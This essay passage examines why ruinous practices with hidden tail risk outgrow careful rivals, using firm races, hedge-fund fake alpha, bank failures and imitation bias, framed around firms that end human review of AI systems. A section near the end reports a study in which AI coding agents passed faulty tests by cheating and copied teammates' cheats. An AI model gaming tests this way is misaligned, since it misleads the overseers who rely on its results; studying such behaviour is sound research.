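The weakest assumption is that the supervised firm leaves. After 41 years of 4% growth, it is five times its original size and still profitable. It has to leave only if being relatively small hurts it, for instance because its larger rival can undercut its prices or because its investors compare the two. But its managers might stop paying for review long before that. If they stop when the rival is twice their firm's size, which takes about 12 years, there is a 78% chance that the careful practice disappears before the first failure.

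### More rivals and larger prizes

When autonomous firms fail independently, having more of them raises the chance that at least one outgrows the supervised firm. If each has a 44% chance of growing to ten times the supervised firm's size, the chance that at least one does so is 82% with three firms and 94% with five. If one event would destroy all the autonomous firms at once, the chance stays at 44% however many there are.

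Economies of scale speed up displacement because the leader's advantage grows with its relative size. Suppose the gap in log growth widens steadily with the logarithm of the size ratio and has tripled by the time the autonomous firm is ten times its rival's size. Displacement then takes about 23 years instead of 41, and its probability rises to 63%. In a market where most customers want the product most other people use, a much smaller lead may be enough to displace a rival.

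In the extreme case where the leader takes everything, whether a contest favors people who take risks depends on its size and the kind of risk, as Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) showed in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*. Economists have often assumed that such contests favor risk-takers. In the paper's main model, a very large population divides at random into groups of equal size. Each player inherits a gamble, and the player with the highest result in each group produces that group's entire next generation.

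One of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples compares three gambles with the same average payoff. The safe one always pays 1. A moderately risky one pays 1.5 two-thirds of the time and otherwise nothing, and a long shot pays 2.5 one-third of the time and otherwise 0.25. In contests between two players, the moderately risky gamble beats the safe one more often than not, the safe one beats the long shot, and the long shot beats the moderately risky one. Risk alone therefore doesn't decide who wins. In a group of ten, however, a single long-shot player beats nine safe players a third of the time, more than three times the one-in-ten chance that an equal share would give. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups selection favors the gamble with the best chance of very high results, however bad its other results are.

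An autonomous firm with a hidden tail risk earns slightly more than a supervised firm in almost every year. In a contest over one year's growth, it therefore has a 98% chance of beating any number of supervised firms. A lone supervised firm wins only if all its autonomous rivals fail that year.

### Aiming for rank instead of growth

Kelly's rule maximizes the growth of an investor's own capital. An investor who cares about their share of everyone's capital may need to take different risks. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) models two investors who each split their money between two assets. One investor's split is fixed, and the other chooses the split that maximizes their expected share of the combined wealth at a later date.

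In their example, the risky asset either doubles or halves with equal probability, and the safe asset keeps its value. Kelly's rule puts half the money in each. Over one period, their formula gives quite different results when the rival departs from Kelly's rule.

| Rival's holding of the risky asset | Best holding for an investor with 10% of the wealth | Best holding for an investor with 90% of the wealth |
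|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27% |
| 50% (Kelly's rule) | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 73% |

The larger investor moves toward the rival's choice because similar results protect its lead. The smaller investor moves away from the rival's choice because it catches up most when the rival does badly. If both follow Kelly's rule, neither can gain by changing. Over an endless horizon, only long-run growth matters, whatever the starting shares.

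By this logic, a large careful firm has a reason to take on some of the same risk as a reckless challenger, even when it would rather not, while a small careful firm has a reason to stay careful. Suppose a supervised firm holds 10% of a market, an autonomous firm holds the rest, and any failure is fatal. There is a 2% chance that the autonomous firm fails next year and leaves the supervised firm with the whole market. Otherwise, the supervised firm's share falls to 9.5%. Its expected share therefore rises to 11.3%, but this is a good bet only for owners who can tolerate losing market share nearly every year.

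Lo and colleagues rule out total loss, which limits what their model can show about ruin. The choice of goal matters more once ruin is possible. An investor who maximizes their expected share treats ruin as a share of zero and may accept a small chance of it. Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2019), in *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, instead use the logarithm of an investor's share, which is minus infinity when the share is zero, so no gain can make up for ruin. They prove that exactly one strategy is best by their criterion.

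When only rank counts, players who are behind may also gamble at bad odds. Rtischev's *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest* models players who start with unequal amounts of money and can bet on a lottery that loses money on average. The poorer players bet anyway, which pushes the richer ones to bet defensively. A careful firm that has fallen far behind might likewise adopt the risky practice late, when it has the least capital to absorb a failure.

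### Banks that grew fast

Banks are a natural place to look for this race because a bank can grow quickly by making loans that more careful banks refuse. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why does fast loan growth predict poor performance for banks?*, studied 664 publicly traded American banks with at least $2 billion in assets, using data from 1972 to 2013. For each year, they sorted the banks into four groups by loan growth over the previous three years.

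When the banks were sorted, the fastest-growing group looked more profitable and safer than the slowest. Its return on assets was 0.21 percentage points higher, against a sample average of 0.77%, and it was setting aside much less for bad loans. Three years later, both differences had reversed. Over those three years, shareholders in the fast-growing banks earned about 7.4 percentage points a year less than those in the slow-growing ones. The fast-growing banks were also roughly five percentage points more likely to have a return among the worst 5% in the sample, though not in the first year.

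Fahlenbrach and colleagues think it more likely that everyone was too optimistic about the loans than that managers knowingly made bad ones for the sake of their pay. Stock analysts expected the fast growers to keep growing faster and later lowered their forecasts, and it seems implausible that boards, auditors and regulators all missed deliberate gambling for forty years. Of the 596 banks in the three-year comparison, 256 spent time in both the fastest-growing and slowest-growing groups, so fast growth was often a phase.

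In this sample, bad loans usually hurt a bank before it had grown much larger than its rivals. If two banks start at the same size and one grows 20 percentage points faster each year, its loan book is only about 1.7 times as large after three years. But some booms last longer. Liberty Street Economics' *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), which summarizes research on more than 5,000 American bank failures since 1865, traces many of them to rapid growth over the preceding decade, which is long enough for a bank growing at 30% a year to become roughly ten times the size of one growing at 4%. The full study, *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), found that failures are highly predictable from public accounts, which suggests that careful rivals and lenders could often have foreseen them.

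Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found that the large banks around the world whose shares did best in 2006 tended to do worst during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, reports their figures for 164 banks in 32 countries. The quarter of banks with the worst crisis returns lost 85% on average, after gaining 39% in 2006. The quarter with the best crisis returns lost 15%, after gaining 26%. Leaving out the first half of 2007, $100 invested in the first group at the start of 2006 would have shrunk to about $20, while $100 in the second would have grown to about $107.

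Banks with boards usually considered more shareholder-friendly generally fared worse. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that these banks had taken risks that shareholders were rewarding at the time. The more cautious banks had trailed by 13 percentage points in 2006, a gap they could survive. Share prices can't show which banks would have failed without government help, so this is evidence that the risky banks lost their lead, but not that the market removed them.

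### Cautious managers in the technology bubble

Risky rivals can drive out careful investment managers much faster than careful banks, because the managers' clients can take their money elsewhere. In the two years before March 2000, the most expensive Nasdaq technology stocks quadrupled in price. A manager who avoided them could fall behind by a factor of four without making a loss.

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines the stock holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. These managers did not bet against the bubble. When the Nasdaq peaked, they had 31% of their stock portfolios in expensive technology stocks, which made up 21% of the whole market. They also sold many individual stocks before the prices collapsed, so they seem to have known the stocks were overpriced. Tiger Management, the large manager with the least exposure to technology,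 did not survive until the bubble burst.

Tiger's founder, Julian Robertson, announced on March 30, 2000 that he was closing its funds. *Tiger Management closes* (Karchmer, 2000) reports that Tiger's assets had fallen from about $20 billion in 1998 to about $6.5 billion. Robertson blamed the rush into internet stocks and the withdrawals that followed. But Tiger had also lost $2 billion betting against the Japanese yen, so it is not a clear example of a careful firm that closed before its riskier rivals failed.

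The British manager Tony Dye is a clearer example. As chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, he thought shares were overpriced, and by 1996 he had begun moving large sums of clients' money into cash. According to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008), the firm ranked 66th out of 67 for performance in 1999 and was losing clients rapidly. *Tony Dye RIP*, a blog post that quotes a Telegraph obituary, says funds under management fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion. The firm removed Dye in early 2000, shortly before the market began to fall.

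The crash proved Dye right about prices, but by then he had lost his job. Phillips & Drew kept his general approach for a while and soon benefited from it. The Independent's *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table* reports that the firm's main fund rose from 63rd out of 67 to first in a single quarter, although it was still 63rd over twelve months. Within about three years, the firm's owner, UBS, had dropped the name and the investment style.

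Dye's clients may have acted reasonably when they left. He had argued since 1995 that the market was too expensive, and anyone who followed him missed several years of large gains. When a manager lags the market for four years, clients can't easily tell whether the manager is early or wrong.

### How careful firms outlast the race

Careful firms sometimes survive long enough to buy what is left of their riskier rivals. JPMorgan Chase, which had avoided some of the riskiest mortgage business, bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 and the banking operations of Washington Mutual that September. These purchases are an imperfect example of caution being rewarded, because the Federal Reserve helped finance the first one and JPMorgan later paid heavily to settle claims over mortgage securities the two firms had sold.

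In the original race, where the autonomous firm grows at 10% and the supervised firm at 4%, the supervised firm is slightly more likely than not to win. When it wins, it waits an average of about 18 years for the autonomous firm to fail. Few managers stay in their jobs that long, so the supervised firm needs owners who will accept falling behind under several successive managers.

A careful firm can outlast risky rivals more easily when investors can't withdraw its capital. When Julian Robertson's hedge fund Tiger closed, the Mail & Guardian noted that Warren Buffett had also avoided internet companies and underperformed. But shareholders in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, could sell their shares to someone else but could not take money out of the business. Outside investors couldn't withdraw Robertson's own fortune either. Lincoln Daily News' *Julian Robertson's second dalliance with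 investors disappoints* reports that his fortune later grew from about $1.5 billion to $3.4 billion, helped by his stakes in about 50 young investment firms. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with more capital, more deposits and less fragile funding did better in the financial crisis.

A niche lets a firm survive at a smaller size. If the supervised firm can survive on 1% of the market instead of 9%, because some customers insist on human review, its rival has to become about 100 times as large as the supervised firm to displace it. That lowers the chance of displacement from 44% to 19%. Long contracts alone have a smaller effect. If they keep the autonomous firm from gaining any market share for five years, the chance falls only to about 39%, and the same kind of contract can later keep the autonomous firm's customers from switching to its rivals.

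Regulation can narrow the growth gap between risky and careful firms. A rule that held the autonomous firm to 7% growth in ordinary years would roughly double the time it needs to displace its rivals and cut the chance that it does so to 19%, without making failures any rarer. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks in countries with more restrictions on their activities fared better in the crisis, but they found no systematic evidence that stronger regulation helped in general. The restricted banks had not looked less risky before the crisis. They may have done better simply because the rules had kept them out of businesses that later collapsed.

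## How does performance pay reward hidden tail risk?

Tony Dye lost his job because clients judged him by his results each year. A manager whose bonus depends on yearly results has a reason to do the opposite of what Dye did and take a risk that earns a little in most years and loses a great deal in a few. Investors call returns above a suitable benchmark "alpha" and usually treat them as a sign of skill. Fake alpha looks like such a return but is really payment for carrying a hidden risk of rare, large losses. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) quotes the economist Raghuram Rajan, who described it as "appearing to create excess returns but actually taking on hidden tail risk."

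### A fund that sold crash insurance

The simplest way to produce fake alpha is to sell put options. A put option on a stock index gives its buyer the right to sell the index at a fixed price, called the strike. If the strike is well below the current price, the option works like insurance against a crash. The seller collects a premium from the buyer and owes nothing more in most months, but owes a large sum after a steep fall.

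Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners that only sold put options on the S&P 500. The fund started with $10 million and traded at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The options expired within three months, and their strike prices were about 7% below the index.

| | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
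| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Value of $1 after eight years | about $27 | about $3.70 |

The fund lost about a third of its value in August and September 1998, when Russia's default disrupted markets, but it recovered by the end of November and finished the year up 87%. An investor could easily have taken this as evidence that the manager knew how to handle a crisis.

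The fund's first trade could have ruined it. With the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 and collected about $1.06 million. If the index had fallen by 20% before the options expired, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than it had. The S&P 500 had fallen by about that much in one day in October 1987, a little over four years before the simulation begins.

This happened to the fund manager Victor Niederhoffer, who had sold S&P 500 puts, in October 1997. *Option Strategies* reprints part of his letter to investors. He wrote that "we were successful for a long time," but that the funds' equity appeared to be gone and one more day might have saved them.

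Lo doesn't object to selling this kind of insurance. Catastrophe reinsurers do it openly, and they estimate the odds of a loss and hold reserves based on those estimates. The problem arises when investors mistake the premiums for skill and pay the manager accordingly.

### How to copy a skilled manager's record

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) worked out how far an unskilled manager can exploit performance pay by hiding tail risk. Suppose a skilled manager beats safe bonds by 10% every year, and an unskilled manager with $100 million in bonds wants to report the same results.

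The unskilled manager sells options that each pay $1 if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain day, and nothing otherwise. The manager chooses the level so that each option sells for about 9.1 cents. Selling 110 million of them brings in $10 million, so the fund now has $110 million. If the market ends below that level, paying the buyers takes all of it and the fund is wiped out. Otherwise, the fund keeps everything and reports a 10% gain on top of the interest from its bonds.

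The price of the options limits the chance of a wipeout. Stocks earn more than safe bonds on average, so buyers of protection against a fall pay at least its average payout. An option that costs 9.1 cents therefore has at most a 9.1% chance of paying out, and the fund has at least a 91% chance of surviving the year.

The same method works for any target. To multiply the fund's value by a factor *x*, the manager sells options priced at 1 − 1/*x*, and the fund survives with a probability of at least 1/*x*. If the targets for successive years are x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, the chance of matching the whole record is at least

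1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

If a skilled manager earns an excess return of 10% a year, Foster and Young's mimic has a 91% chance of matching that record for one year, 62% for five years and 39% for ten. The mimic doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. The mimic adds no value on average, because a 91% chance of $110 million is worth about $100 million.

Hedge funds have traditionally charged "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the profit above a benchmark. With bonds yielding 5%, the $100 million fund grows to $115.5 million in a good year, and the manager collects about $4.4 million. The mimic keeps that money even if the fund collapses the next year. Foster and Young estimate that over ten years the skilled manager earns more than $80 million and the mimic more than $40 million on average. The mimic's investors, who could have earned 5% a year in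 bonds, earn no more than about 1% a year on average after fees.

Mimics are paid at least as well as the managers they copy, relative to the returns they deliver. A mimic who aims for *x* may collect the fee only 1/*x* as often, but also delivers only 1/*x* of the return. Until the crash, the mimic and the copied manager have the same record, so they attract the same amount of new money.

Performance pay can reward hidden tail risk even when the manager is honest. Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely believes they can outsmart the market has the same incentives as a con artist, and investors fare equally badly with either.

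### Can a better contract screen out the mimics?

A high-water mark lets a manager earn a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. It should stop managers from charging twice for the same gains, but it has no effect on the mimic, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it fails.

Postponing bonuses reduces the mimic's average pay only modestly. Suppose the manager receives the 20% bonus only when the fund closes after ten years. If the mimic's fund survives, it will have grown to about $352 million, and the bonus will be about $43 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus, but the mimic receives it only if the fund survives. With a 61% chance of a crash, the average bonus is about $17 million. Bonuses paid every year would have averaged about $20 million, so the delay costs the mimic only about $3 million, before interest. The difference is small because the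 bonus grows with the fake returns roughly as fast as the chance of collecting it shrinks.

A clawback takes back past bonuses after a failure. Even a mimic who has to return all of them loses none of their own money, so the gamble is still worth trying. In a later version of the work, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that neither postponement nor clawbacks will eliminate gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

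Requiring managers to keep their own money in the fund seems more promising because they then share the loss, but they can still profit from the fake strategy. Before fees, the strategy breaks even on average, so it doesn't lower the expected value of the manager's stake, and the manager also collects fees from the other investors. Managers may also be able to offset their share of the risk with trades elsewhere. The expected-value argument assumes that managers care only about averages. Foster and Young reply that a cautious manager could spread the risk across several funds with independent gambles. That seems the weakest part of their case, since a manager with most of their savings in one fund would probably worry a lot about a 61% chance of losing them.

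The last remedy is a penalty for failure, which the manager guarantees with a deposit. Suppose the manager has to deposit $20 million for a year and loses it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have earned an extra $2 million by investing that money privately, so they won't run the fund for a fee of less than $2 million. The mimic has a 91% chance of earning the fee and a 9% chance of losing the deposit, and breaks even when

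0.909 × fee = 0.091 × $20 million,

which also gives a fee of $2 million. The two thresholds are equal for any deposit and any target return. A penalty large enough to keep out the mimics therefore keeps out the skilled managers too.

Foster and Young warn that hedge funds could become a "market for lemons", like a used-car market where buyers won't pay enough for good cars because they can't tell them from bad ones. They think skilled managers will have to reveal more about their strategies and risks, because no contract based only on past returns can separate them from mimics.

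Even full disclosure of positions may not reveal the tail risk. Lo imagined a second fund that trades 500 stocks without selling any options. It buys more of each stock when the price drops and sells when it rises, in amounts that reproduce the results of having sold puts. In his example, one stock falls from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, and the fund's holding rises from 5,850 shares to about 33,000. Someone reading the list of trades would probably think the fund was just hunting for bargains. Investors would need to know how the fund would fare in a crash, which they can't read directly from a list of its holdings.

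Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful about contracts. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill from returns, and the manager can secretly take any gamble that breaks even on average. In a simplified version, the most attractive gamble is to sell disaster insurance and disguise it with random noise. Managers are more tempted to gamble if they are impatient, if their skill would work equally well in a bigger fund, and if a good record would strongly impress investors. "Fallen stars", who showed early promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

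Makarov and Plantin show that a long-term contract can remove a manager's temptation to gamble. It postpones pay to dates that depend on cumulative performance, and adjusts the promised amount so that the manager never has a better offer elsewhere. The contract works because gambling can mislead investors only until they learn the manager's true skill from the record. If the loss has a 2% chance of happening each year, this may take longer than a career. Makarov and Plantin also find that a high-water mark prevents gambling if investors leave their money in place, but generally fails if they add money after good results and withdraw it after bad ones.

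### Evidence from hedge funds

Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, studied 6,252 hedge funds from 1994 to 2009. They measured tail risk each month from the most extreme daily falls in individual stocks, and sorted the funds by how badly they had done when tail risk rose. The most exposed fifth then earned an average of 0.85% a month, compared with 0.36% for the least exposed fifth, a difference of about 6% a year. Much of what looks like skill in such funds could therefore be payment for bearing the risk of a crash.

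The exposure also lasted. Among 603 funds still operating in mid-2007, each extra percentage point of loss in 1998 was associated with an extra 0.56 points of loss between July 2007 and December 2008. This comparison excludes funds that the 1998 crisis destroyed.

Young funds were more exposed, perhaps because new managers need an impressive record to attract money. Funds with high-water marks and funds whose managers had none of their own money invested were also more exposed. The last result suggests that a manager's own investment may help more in practice than in Foster and Young's theory, although cautious managers may simply be more willing to invest in their own funds. Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2015), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, also found that managers' incentives and freedom of action help determine a fund's tail risk.

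None of this proves that investors were deceived, since some may have understood the risk and wanted the premium. But investors often paid fees on profits that later disappeared. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimated the fees of nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016. The funds' contracts set performance fees at 19% of profits on average, but investors paid 49.6% of their total profits in these fees. Once management fees were also deducted, investors kept 36 cents of each dollar their money earned above a safe return.

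Half of the gap exists because investors can't set one fund's losses against another's gains. If one fund makes $10 million and another loses $10 million, their investors together have made nothing but still owe the first manager a bonus. In 2008, the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, but investors paid $4.4 billion in performance fees.

Most of the rest arises because investors withdraw their money after losses, or managers close the fund. A high-water mark lets investors earn back their losses before paying another bonus, but they lose that right when they leave. Ordinary ups and downs can produce these results, so the results aren't evidence that managers deliberately took on the risk of rare disasters. They do show that managers can keep their bonuses after the profits that justified them are lost.

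### The dispute over bank executives

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bankers' pay for encouraging excessive risks. Others answered that the executives had lost fortunes along with their shareholders. The chief executive of Bear Stearns, for example, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008, before the bank's collapse, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. These sums were well above what their holdings had been worth at the start of the period, roughly $800 million at Bear Stearns and $600 million at Lehman. The banks recovered none of the bonuses. Shareholders who held their shares throughout lost most of their investment.

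*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined a wider group of 95 financial institutions and found little evidence that pay was to blame. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price did worse, whereas they should have done better if short-term incentives had caused the losses. An increase of one standard deviation in the dollar value of these share-price incentives was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Larger cash bonuses and option awards didn't predict worse results, and the executives didn't sell their shares ahead of the crisis.

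Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, compare 14 of the largest American financial institutions with 37 banks that took no money from the government's main rescue program, and mostly side with Bebchuk and colleagues. Their example is a project that makes $500 million five times out of six and otherwise loses $5 billion, for an average loss of about $417 million a year. If investors believe that the bad outcome would cost only $1 billion, the project looks profitable and the share price rises. Executives can then sell shares during the good years, and may make money overall even if the bank fails. Bhagat and Bolton would make executives hold their stock until two to four years after they leave.

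The two sides' facts are more compatible than their conclusions. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for unusual selling in 2007 and 2008, but executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had been cashing out routinely for years. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who kept so many shares can't have foreseen the collapse. So the executives probably didn't gamble knowingly, although their pay would have rewarded them for it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results also suggest that paying executives in stock won't prevent a disaster if shareholders misjudge the risk as badly as executives do.

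### Deferral and clawback rules

Regulators have since made deferral and clawbacks common in banking, but the periods are short compared with the gaps between rare disasters. European Union law generally requires larger banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, for at least four or five years. In October 2025, British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers by about half, to four years. If the chance of failure is 2% each year, there is a 92% chance that four years will pass without one.

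An American rule from 2022 requires listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay if it was based on accounts that the company later has to correct. It covers the three years before the correction and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong. But a firm that carries a tail risk may report its profits accurately every year, so when the loss comes, there may be no earlier accounts to correct and no pay to recover under the rule.

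Performance pay isn't always harmful. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual funds did better when their managers' pay depended explicitly on performance, especially over longer periods. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, studied European and offshore mutual funds that charge performance fees for beating a market benchmark. Stronger short-term incentives led managers to take more risk relative to the benchmark, but the effect nearly disappeared when managers had a lot of future fee income to lose. It was less clear whether the extra risk hurt investors. Both studies concern risks that show up in ordinary returns, so they are weak evidence about hidden tail risk.

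### Managers who cut safeguards

The same incentive exists wherever managers receive a share of yearly savings and a safeguard prevents losses only in rare years. Suppose the supervised firm has $100 million in capital and pays its manager a tenth of any increase in yearly profit. If the manager ends human review of the AI systems' actions, growth in an ordinary year rises from 4% to 10%. That adds $6 million to profit in the first year and earns the manager a $600,000 bonus. A manager who keeps the review gets no bonus and, in most years, can't point to a disaster it prevented.

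Even if every failure destroys the firm, the owners also gain on average when the yearly hazard is below about 5.5%. A mimic who sold options to fake the same extra growth might run about the same yearly risk of ruin. But the manager's bonus in an ordinary year is the same at any hazard. At a 10% hazard, the firm can expect to shrink by 1% a year instead of growing by 4%, yet a manager who leaves after five years still has a 59% chance of collecting every bonus without a failure.

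Option sellers receive a market price for the risk they take, so they can fake a larger return only by accepting a larger chance of a crash. No market prices the risk of skipping a review. A manager may therefore accept a 10% hazard for savings that would justify only a 5% hazard, and may not realize it.

Transparency should be easier here than in a hedge fund. A board may not be able to find a hidden tail risk in the trading records of 500 stocks, but it can check whether people still review the work, and it can leave the savings from ending that review out of the manager's bonus calculation.

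## Why do ruinous practices return after the firms that used them fail?

A bankruptcy removes one firm that used a risky practice, but others can still take it up. Existing firms may copy competitors that use it and haven't failed yet, and new firms may start out using it. Pay that rewards yearly profit makes both more likely, but a practice can return even if every manager wants the firm to last.

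### What the top performers have in common

Managers who want better results often study the most successful firms in their industry. This favors practices with variable results, because firms that take big risks produce much of both the best and the worst results. Suppose an industry has 800 careful firms and 200 risk-takers, and each group's yearly returns follow a bell curve. The careful firms average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the risk-takers average 3%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Despite their lower average, the risk-takers produce about 57 of the 100 best results in a typical year, along with about 76 of the 100 worst. The single best performer is almost certain to be a risk-taker.

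A manager who also studied the worst performers would notice the problem, but many of those firms go out of business and leave little trace. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) calls this the undersampling of failure and shows that a risky practice with no effect on performance across all firms can seem to improve it among the survivors. According to Krakovsky (2004), the idea came to Denrell in a seminar about people who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win support from skeptics. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly."

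Firms that use a practice with rare losses can become the largest in their industry without spectacular gains. Suppose an industry starts with 500 supervised and 500 autonomous firms of the same size, but the autonomous firms' hazard is 10% instead of 2% and every failure is fatal. Total autonomous capital then shrinks by 1% a year on average, while supervised capital grows by 4%. After ten years, only about 174 autonomous firms are left, but each is 75% larger than any supervised firm, so they fill the top tenth of the industry. A consultant who studied only those firms would recommend ending human review. A list of the original 1,000 firms would show that all the supervised firms survived and almost two-thirds of the autonomous ones failed.

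Copying the second-best performers instead of the best wouldn't help here, because every surviving autonomous firm outranks every supervised one. In other settings it is sometimes wiser. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American music charts, in which acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 did better with their next single than acts that had reached the top 20.

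### An experiment with a copy button

Missing data is only part of the problem, because people may copy the winners even when they can look up all the losers. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested this with 176 people at the University of Heidelberg, in an experiment that imitated trading platforms such as eToro, where customers can automatically copy another customer's trades.

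Each participant chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. One asset was safe. The riskiest could rise fastest, but in each of up to 40 periods it had a 4% chance of crashing to a low price and staying there. Participants knew the odds and could simulate the risky assets as often as they liked before choosing.

Everyone then chose again. One group of 80 repeated the task, and 32.5% picked the riskiest asset. Another 48 people first saw a ranking of the first group's earlier choices and profits, starting with the highest earner. In this group, 48% picked the riskiest asset. The remaining 48 saw the same ranking with a copy button beside each entry. Clicking it would pay them whatever that person earned in the second round. In this group, 65% either picked the riskiest asset or copied someone who had picked it in the first round.

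Seventeen participants used the copy button, 12 of them to copy the top earner. More cautious people were more likely to copy, although copying usually meant following someone who had taken a large risk. The ranking included all the bad results, but participants had to click through several screens to reach them. Of those who had a copy button, 29% never looked past the top five, compared with 4% of those who saw only the ranking.

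The rise from 48% to 65% amounts to eight people, so the button's extra effect is less certain than the ranking's effect. The copiers also did well because the top earner happened to switch to a low-risk asset in the second round, which they could not have known would happen.

Copying, like crowding, can turn separate risks into a shared one. Apesteguia and colleagues found that 5% of the copied traders on eToro accounted for about 93% of the copying. If one of these traders carries a hidden tail risk, everyone copying that trader will lose money at the same time when the loss occurs.

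### How talk about successes spreads a practice

News and conversation can leave out failures too. *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models firms that decide one after another whether to adopt a risky project. Each firm sees some of its predecessors' results but is more likely to hear about a success than a failure, and it doesn't allow for this.

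Let *p* be the probability that a bad project fails, and let β be how many times likelier firms are to hear about a success than a failure. Visible successes will outnumber visible failures in the long run if

β > p / (1 − p).

Above this threshold, firms may keep adopting a losing project forever. If the project fails three times out of four, the threshold is 3. Firms that hear about every success but only one failure in five will hear about roughly 25 successes and 15 failures from 100 attempts.

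This can lead to a permanent mistake. In one case of the model, a success gains as much as a failure loses, and firms initially think there is a 60% chance that the project is good, meaning it would succeed three times out of four. If the project is actually bad, there is a 40% chance that firms never stop adopting it. If they saw every result, they would be certain to abandon it eventually.

Hirshleifer and Plotkin expect the bias to be strongest for small start-ups, which often fail unnoticed. The press does report the failures of a company like Ford, so one famous bankruptcy may discourage a practice more than many small ones.

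Investors' conversations can have a similar effect. *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2018) presents a model in which people talk more about their gains than their losses, and listeners take the stories at face value. Strategies with variable returns produce more impressive stories, so they can spread even if they earn somewhat less on average. Rare, very large gains also help a strategy spread. A practice with rare losses lacks this advantage, but its users have a good result to talk about almost every year.

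However, risky ideas don't always spread well. *Social Contagion and the Survival of Diverse Investment Styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) adapts Brennan and Lo's model of inherited behavior to investors, who win converts in proportion to their returns. Fluctuations specific to one style then make it less popular, as shared risks do to a behavior in the original model. They can instead make it more popular if very high returns attract a disproportionate number of converts.

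Betting repeatedly on the coin that gains 50% or loses 40% shrinks a bettor's capital in the long run, but the strategy can still spread. If a good year triples the number of people who follow it and a bad year cuts that number by 40%, the following grows by about 34% a year. Hirshleifer and colleagues compare this kind of idea to a virus that spreads at the expense of its hosts.

### AI agents that copy each other's cheats

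AI agents that work in teams can also learn bad shortcuts from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and was told not to write code just to pass that test. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule, but 94% did in teams where they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

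Rejecting the cheats gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the team's records went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat gives other agents a kind of permission, but that they can also learn a method that passes the test by seeing the cheat in the records. A public report that explains how a failed company made its money might teach others the method in the same way.

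Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they warned others about the faulty test. In a smaller experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

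All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and cheating carried no risk of disaster, so the results are only indirect evidence about ruinous practices. But they suggest that a shortcut could spread through a company's AI agents without any manager deciding to adopt it.

### The balance of entry and failure

When every firm that used a practice has failed, none is left to copy it from, but new firms can still revive it because skipping a costly precaution is an obvious way to undercut established competitors.

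Let *E* be the number of new firms that enter with the practice each year, *h* the share of its users that fail, and *c* the share that give it up. Each user also inspires an average of *b* existing firms to adopt it each year. The number of users, *N*, stays constant when arrivals match departures:

E + bN = (h + c)N, so N = E / (h + c − b).

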